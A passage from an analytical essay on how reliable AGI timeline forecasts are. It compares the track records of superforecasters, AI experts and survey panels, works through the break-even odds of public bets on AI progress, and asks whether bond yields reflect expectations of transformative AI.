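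Timing explains more of the difference between forecasts. In its previous public forecast, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32 percent chance by late 2042. In January, its members' average year for a 50 percent chance was 2041. That is a rise of about 18 percentage points for nearly the same deadline, though the group describes its old numbers as "a bit lower". It attributes the change to more thought, time spent using the newest systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI.

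Samotsvety's members had also studied AI more closely than most of the tournament's superforecasters. This may have made them better informed, or, as the group admits, people who already thought AI was important may have been more likely to take part. The group's track record doesn't show which explanation is right, because it comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. A reader asked whether members were also making one-year forecasts about AI. Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote the post, replied that he had written down some expectations about the next language models but didn't intend to share them on the forum. Those expectations would have been far more useful to an outsider than the team's record on elections.

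The forecast isn't independent of *AI 2027* either, since Eli Lifland contributed to both.

### An olympiad medal at 2.3 percent

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition problems, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

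| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the experts by less. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depend on language models improving faster than people expected. Counting them as a single surprise would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1, and the right figure lies somewhere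 between these two.

Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such lead. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For example, the superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

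The superforecasters expected less technological progress than the specialists did in both hydrogen and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Their caution may be sensible, because most things change slowly. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

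Scores on short-term questions are a doubtful guide to how well someone can forecast AGI, because a person who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen scores well until the year AGI arrives.

The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. In a sample of 169 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so the result rules out a strong link but not a weak one. It also concerns risk rather than dates, and someone can expect AGI in 2029 and still think it will be safe. The accuracy scores cover questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they may not reveal a link between dates and accuracy on AI alone.

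The two groups' answers suggest such a link, since the experts gave higher probabilities both to the benchmark results and to AGI by 2030. But this is only one comparison, and the groups differ in many other ways.

### What the researchers' surveys got right

AI researchers have a longer record. The 2016 survey by AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing simple computer code. In 2023, Patrick Levermore scored their answers in "Scoring forecasts from the 2016 'Expert Survey on Progress in AI'". By his reading, the researchers had expected nine of the milestones by then, and ten had been reached.

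The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore found that the score would have been 0.26 if the researchers had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, so their overall pace was about right. They were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first, since answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25. Levermore had to use his own judgment on several milestones, and he doubted that accuracy on them was much evidence of accuracy on longer-term questions.

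The good record up to early 2023 didn't carry over even to the next few years of the same kind of question. 80,000 Hours points out that the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024, and perhaps in 2023.

The researchers' long-term answers are inconsistent. In 2023 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, but a 25 percent chance of HLMI by the early 2030s. These estimates conflict because HLMI would have to do that job along with every other task.

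The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt got a similar result from professional forecasters, whom he paid in 2021 to predict the best MATH score for June 2022. They expected about 13 percent, but the best score was 50 percent. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters went on underestimating benchmark scores in later rounds, while machine-learning researchers improved. The difference between the groups fits the tournament's result and suggests that knowledge of AI helps on questions about AI, at least over a year or two.

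### The expert panel's record so far

The institute's current panel could become the best evidence, because the same people answer short-term questions and give dates for AGI. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's median date for AGI, if AGI arrives this century, is 2050.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long the best 80 percent time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The survey was open when METR announced this, so some panellists may have known the result when they answered.

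In either case, the forecast left almost no room for progress in the rest of the year. The record can fall only if METR remeasures the same model and gets a lower value. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 3.1 hours in March to about 7.5 hours by the end of December. The panel's forecast will look accurate only if growth nearly stopped or if METR's tasks prove too short to measure it.

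In an earlier round, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast was 14 percent, but a model has scored 33 percent. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

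This comparison needs more caution than the one about time horizons. The benchmark's designers keep adding problems from recent contests, so a model's score depends on which problems it was given, as well as on how many attempts it had. A forecast and a result are comparable only if they refer to the same problems and number of attempts. Panellists also disagreed widely, and many of them may have expected 33 percent or more even though the median forecast was 14 percent. The result is therefore evidence against the median forecast, but not against every panellist's forecast.

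People with short timelines did better on some similar questions. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which half the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. One exception was SWE-bench Verified, where the median was too high and participants with later dates were presumably closer. Forecasters with early dates tend to be more accurate than those with late dates when progress beats expectations, and less accurate when it falls short. One year of results isn't enough to tell which will happen more often before 2030.

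### Tetlock's forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, has also studied much longer-range forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner write that the accuracy of the political experts he had followed declined toward chance about five years out.

Tetlock and colleagues later reported somewhat more encouraging results in "Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics" (2023). They scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

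If AI follows the same pattern, the AI experts' lead on short-term AI questions is a reason to expect their longer-term forecasts to be more accurate too. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. A country takes many years to build a nuclear weapon, and outsiders can often see it trying. AI capabilities have sometimes changed a lot within a single year, so the pattern may not apply to them.

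A good recent record on AI is better evidence that someone's probability of AGI by 2030 is accurate than that their median date is. For a forecast made in late 2026, 2030 is within the five-year limit, but choosing between a median of 2037 and one of 2060 requires forecasting far beyond it.

Short-term accuracy might not help much in predicting long-term accuracy, even if the two are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 (an invented figure) and a forecaster's short-term accuracy is two standard deviations above average, better than about 98 percent of her peers. Her expected long-term accuracy is then only 0.4 standard deviations above average, which would put her ahead of about two thirds of her peers.

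### How much should a missed benchmark move a late date?

Many people who gave late dates for AGI also underestimated AI's recent progress. Some readers think this discredits their dates. If a forecaster thought AI was many years from an olympiad gold medal and it won one in three, she misjudged how fast the technology was moving, and she presumably used the same judgment to predict AGI in 2060.

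The tournament contains a direct example. Hadshar put the superforecasters' predictions about spending, hardware and algorithms into Ajeya Cotra's model and got a median of about 2080 for transformative AI, 40 years later than Cotra's own. 80,000 Hours notes that events have already falsified some of the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute. On that model, computing power that grows faster than they predicted means an earlier date. (The superforecasters never endorsed the model, so 2080 isn't strictly their forecast.)

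People who expect AGI later answer that doing well on benchmarks isn't the same as being AGI. An olympiad problem is short, clearly stated and easy to mark. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is learning on the job, or working with other people for months, can be badly wrong about AI's olympiad results and still be right about AGI. People with short timelines have also expected progress sooner than it came, as most of the predictions about 2025 that Jessica Taylor graded show.

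This defence is much stronger for a forecaster who made the distinction in advance by predicting both high benchmark scores and late AGI, as the start-up Mechanize more or less does. The tournament's superforecasters predicted low scores and late AGI, so they would be explaining away a mistake if they now said that the scores never mattered.

In their written arguments from 2022, teams that favoured later dates said that larger models might stop improving, so AGI would need new breakthroughs. Models have kept improving since then, partly through new methods such as training them to reason at length. Defenders of these teams can fairly say that breakthroughs were necessary, but they came quickly, so the teams' dates should still move earlier.

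How much earlier depends on what the rest of the wait consists of. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected AGI in 2060, after 38 years. Let *s* be the share of that time she allotted to the kind of progress benchmarks measure, and suppose that progress turns out to be *k* times as fast as she expected. If the rest takes as long as before and can't happen at the same time, then

new wait = 38 × (*s* ÷ *k* + 1 − *s*).

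| Share that benchmarks measure | Date if that progress is 2 times as fast | Date if it is 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2041 | About 2030 |
| Half | About 2050 | About 2045 |
| A tenth | 2058 | 2057 |

The Python milestone, which took one or two years instead of five, suggests that a factor between two and five is possible on some tasks. The two sides disagree mainly about the share, which nobody has measured. Those who think missed benchmarks discredit late dates put it close to 1, and their opponents put it much lower.

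More short-term results may not resolve disagreements about AGI dates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a debate among 22 people, some of whom gave AI a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and others 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Forecasts of AGI dates should change more than that in response to what happens by 2030, since the arrival of AGI would settle the matter. But the participants' reasons for disagreeing about the long run clearly went well beyond the next few benchmarks.

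The superforecasters' 1 percent for 2030 deserves little weight. They gave it before ChatGPT was released, some of their predictions about computing power have failed, and they assigned an average probability of under 10 percent to AI advances that later happened. Samotsvety's 31 percent has held up better, but mostly because later events have fit it better, not because anyone has tested the team on AI.

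The panel's forecast of 2050 is harder to dismiss because its members made it in 2026, when they already knew about the olympiad and most of the other surprises. Their forecast of the time horizon suggests that they may still be adjusting too slowly. But by the same formula, a wait of 24 years can shrink to four only if at least five sixths of it depends on progress that benchmarks measure, no matter how fast that progress is.

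## Bets on AGI by 2030

Two people who bet on AI have to agree on what would count, by what date, and who decides, and the loser has to give something up. A forecast that only gives a year can leave those terms unsettled and carry no penalty for being wrong.

The odds also reveal something about the bettors' probabilities. Suppose a forecaster risks an amount *L* to win an amount *W*. If she cares only about the money, she should accept when her chance of winning is at least

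*p* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *W*).

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage published the terms of a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage's *break-even probability*, the chance of winning at which his expected gain equals his expected loss, is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91 percent. Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance that AI falls short, so his side of the bet would suit someone with mild doubts as well as someone certain that AI will fall short.

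The table applies the formula to five bets, from the side of whoever expects more from AI.

| Expects more from AI | Opponent | Gain per $1 risked | Break-even probability | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Mitchell Kapor | $1 | 50% | End of 2029 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Bryan Caplan | $1, ignoring interest | 50%, ignoring interest | End of 2029 | Open |
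| Two people who accepted a public offer | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | $1 | 50% | End of 2025 | Won; opponents conceded in 2023 |
| Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | $0.10 | 91% | End of 2027 | Open |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Daniel Litt | $3 | 25% | March 2030 | Won; Litt conceded by August 2026 |

### What the bettors agreed

Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Kapor's *Bet 1* (2002), $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's foundation if he loses. Under the rules, explained in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) and partly quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each exchange typed messages with the computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours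 in total. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance. A win for Kurzweil would show that a machine can converse like a person, but not that it can do most intellectual work.

Caplan, an economist, and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI that doesn't share human goals will end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if that doesn't happen (Caplan, 2017). The bet isn't on AGI itself, so Caplan wins if AGI arrives in 2028 and does no harm. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he later made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn, for $250 against $500.

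In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones on the way to AGI would be reached by 1 January 2026, and two people accepted. Their offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post that gave more than a 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The milestones listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* include a score above 80 percent on every MMLU task and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion.

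Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded in December. One of them later explained in a comment on Manifold that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't noticed they would lose unless progress slowed a lot from past trends. They were wrong about the milestones, but the post they were answering could still be wrong about the danger. The bet's odds also didn't match the post's claim, because someone who gave herself only a 30 percent chance of winning the seven-event bet should have refused it at even odds.

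Brundage's bet has a year left. To win, he needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, including at least one of the three that call for a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance. At that probability he would lose about $16,300 on average. But his public forecasts were in line with the bet. In 2025 he expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, as jessicata records. One of jessicata's readers thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably already do one of the harder-sounding tasks, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.

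### Besiroglu's three to one

Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, lost a bet that AI would progress slowly. In March 2025, he then bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that it would progress fast. Litt, who posts as @littmath, also judges Michael Druggan's bet about mathematical research.

Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), AI must be able by March 2030 to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. It must do this repeatedly, without detailed mathematical guidance, and on at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who was also the judge, explained that the budget was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write such a paper. He said he would lean toward giving Besiroglu the win if the result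 was unclear.

Besiroglu described the bet as "at 3:1 odds in my favor", and Litt, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), wrote that he "gave" Besiroglu 3:1 odds. In the usual language of betting, this means that Litt risked $3 for each $1 that Besiroglu risked. To break even, Besiroglu needed a 25 percent chance that AI would succeed, and Litt needed a 75 percent chance that it would fail. Both could have thought AI would probably fail, so the odds don't show that Besiroglu thought AI was three times as likely to succeed as to fail.

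By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, and admitted that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. In April the users of Besiroglu's Manifold market gave AI only a 63 percent chance. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August that Litt had conceded, more than three years before the deadline. Litt was also the bet's judge and ruled against himself, though it is usually a bad idea to let a bettor judge the bet.

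Litt had also told a trader on Besiroglu's market to expect a win for AI if it proved the Riemann hypothesis autonomously, even though that would be a single achievement. The proof announced in November came too late to count, and it may not have qualified as autonomous. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as joint work by Levent Alpöge and Claude, and Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right starting point before it left him behind.

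Litt did lose another bet because of that proof. Zvi writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Litt had bet at even odds that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and that he could easily have protected himself. Suppose Litt stood to win or lose $200, and the price on a prediction market implied a 5 percent chance of a proof (an invented price). He could have bought a contract for $10 that paid $200 if a proof appeared. He would then have lost only $10 if there was a proof and made $190 if there wasn't.

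The relevance of the *Annals* bet to AGI depends on whether skill at mathematics carries over to other work. One trader on Besiroglu's market calculated that a company could match the journal's annual output of about 40 papers for $4 million. He thought it could spend far more on automated AI research, with much larger effects. But *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

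### Why a bettor's odds may not match her beliefs

The break-even formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner whatever happens. For bets on AGI this is doubtful. If AGI makes everyone rich, an extra $1,000 will hardly matter, and if it kills everyone, nobody can spend it. Suppose a dollar after AGI is worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar without it. Someone who bets on AGI then breaks even at

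*p* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *vW*).

At even odds with *v* = 0.1, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91 percent. A person who is 80 percent sure of AGI would be right to refuse the bet, but an opponent might wrongly conclude that she doesn't believe her own forecast.

Long waits also discourage people from betting. If Kapor and Kurzweil's stakes earned nothing for 27 years while safe bonds paid 2 percent above inflation, the winner would end up with only 17 percent more than if he had bought bonds. Each man would have needed to be 85 percent sure of winning to expect to do as well as with bonds, and two people can disagree strongly about AGI without both being that confident.

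The person who bets on AGI may also be right and still not get paid. The loser might refuse to pay, the website meant to settle the question might close, or the judge might recognise AGI only after the deadline. If she thinks AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by the deadline, and that the judge would then have an 80 percent chance of recognising it in time, her chance of winning is 48 percent, so she should turn down a bet at even odds.

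Publicity has the opposite effect and leads people to accept bets they expect to lose. If Brundage valued the attention at a hypothetical $5,000, whether he won or lost, his break-even probability would fall from 91 to 68 percent. With $100 at stake, as in Yudkowsky's bet, the attention could easily matter more than the money. Musk's silence about Marcus's million-dollar offers is similarly hard to interpret, because winning or losing a million dollars would matter little to him.

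### Caplan's payment in advance

Caplan solved the problem of worthless winnings by having the optimist pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, which Yudkowsky could spend right away. Yudkowsky has to repay $200 only if the world survives.

The 50 percent in the table ignores the 13 years between the two payments. Suppose Yudkowsky values money in 2030 at 2 percent less for each year of waiting, quite apart from any risk that the world ends. Then the $200 is worth

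200 ÷ 1.02¹³ ≈ $155

to him in 2017. He comes out ahead if his chance of having to pay it is below 100 ÷ 155, or 65 percent, so he needs to think the end of the world at least 35 percent likely. If he discounts by 4 percent a year, 17 percent is enough. At 5.5 percent he should take the bet even if he thinks that AI is harmless, because he is simply borrowing at a rate he likes.

A bank loan has the same feature, since the borrower wouldn't have to repay it if the world ended. If Yudkowsky had borrowed the money at 3 percent above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 instead of $200. Unsecured 13-year loans usually have higher rates, but anyone who can borrow at a low rate gains little from a bet like this except a public record of their view.

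Caplan can make a similar comparison between the bet and bonds. If the world ends, he loses his $100 either way. If it survives, bonds at 2 percent would give him $129, so the bet is better as long as the chance of Yudkowsky paying is above 65 percent. The probability of doom therefore doesn't affect his choice between them, which depends on whether he trusts Yudkowsky to pay.

Kokotajlo has made a prepaid bet about AGI itself. He received $1,000 and will owe $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Even if he doesn't discount the later payment, he needs only a 9 percent chance of AGI to break even. The terms are so generous to him that his acceptance is very weak evidence of his timeline.

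### Do interest rates already reflect AGI?

If many investors thought like Yudkowsky, they would all want to borrow now and repay later, and interest rates would rise. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates". They argue that it holds whether AI makes people rich or kills them, because people who expect either have less reason to save. In a standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

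*r* = ρ + *h* + *θg*,

where ρ is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the expected growth in consumption and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, *θ* at 1, growth at 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. If investors came to expect 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, it would be 12 percent. Long-term rates in early 2023 were nowhere near that, and Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 years.

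Real rates have since risen, but not by much. Inflation-protected thirty-year US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5 percent in January 2023 and a little over 2.5 percent at the end of 2025. Similar bonds yielded close to 4 percent around 2000, when few investors were thinking about AGI. Heavy government borrowing and central banks' fight against inflation could explain the recent rise without any effect from AI.

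In "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken each release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. But there were few releases, and other news also moves yields.

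Yields are weaker evidence about AGI dates if people expect money to keep some of its value afterwards. Suppose every investor shared the made-up forecaster's hazards of 10 percent a year until 2030 and 4 percent after that, which imply a 77 percent chance of AGI within 30 years. If they expected money to become worthless when AGI arrived, lenders would want about 5 percentage points a year more interest on a 30-year loan. If they expected it to keep half its value, they would want only about 1.6 points more, which is hard to distinguish from rate changes with other causes.

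People who expect AGI might also save more. A worker who expects a machine to take her job in 2032 has a strong reason to save before then, especially if she thinks owning shares will be the only way to earn an income afterward. Enough savers like her would push interest rates down. Investors who expect AGI by 2030 but think businesses will take decades to use it widely have no reason to expect 10 percent growth soon.

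The most common objection is that investors may be wrong. Chow and his colleagues answer that anyone who knows better can profit by betting on higher rates, for example by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back after their price falls. This bet works only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If rates stay low until AGI arrives, the trader pays to keep her position open for years and collects her winnings when they may be worth very little.
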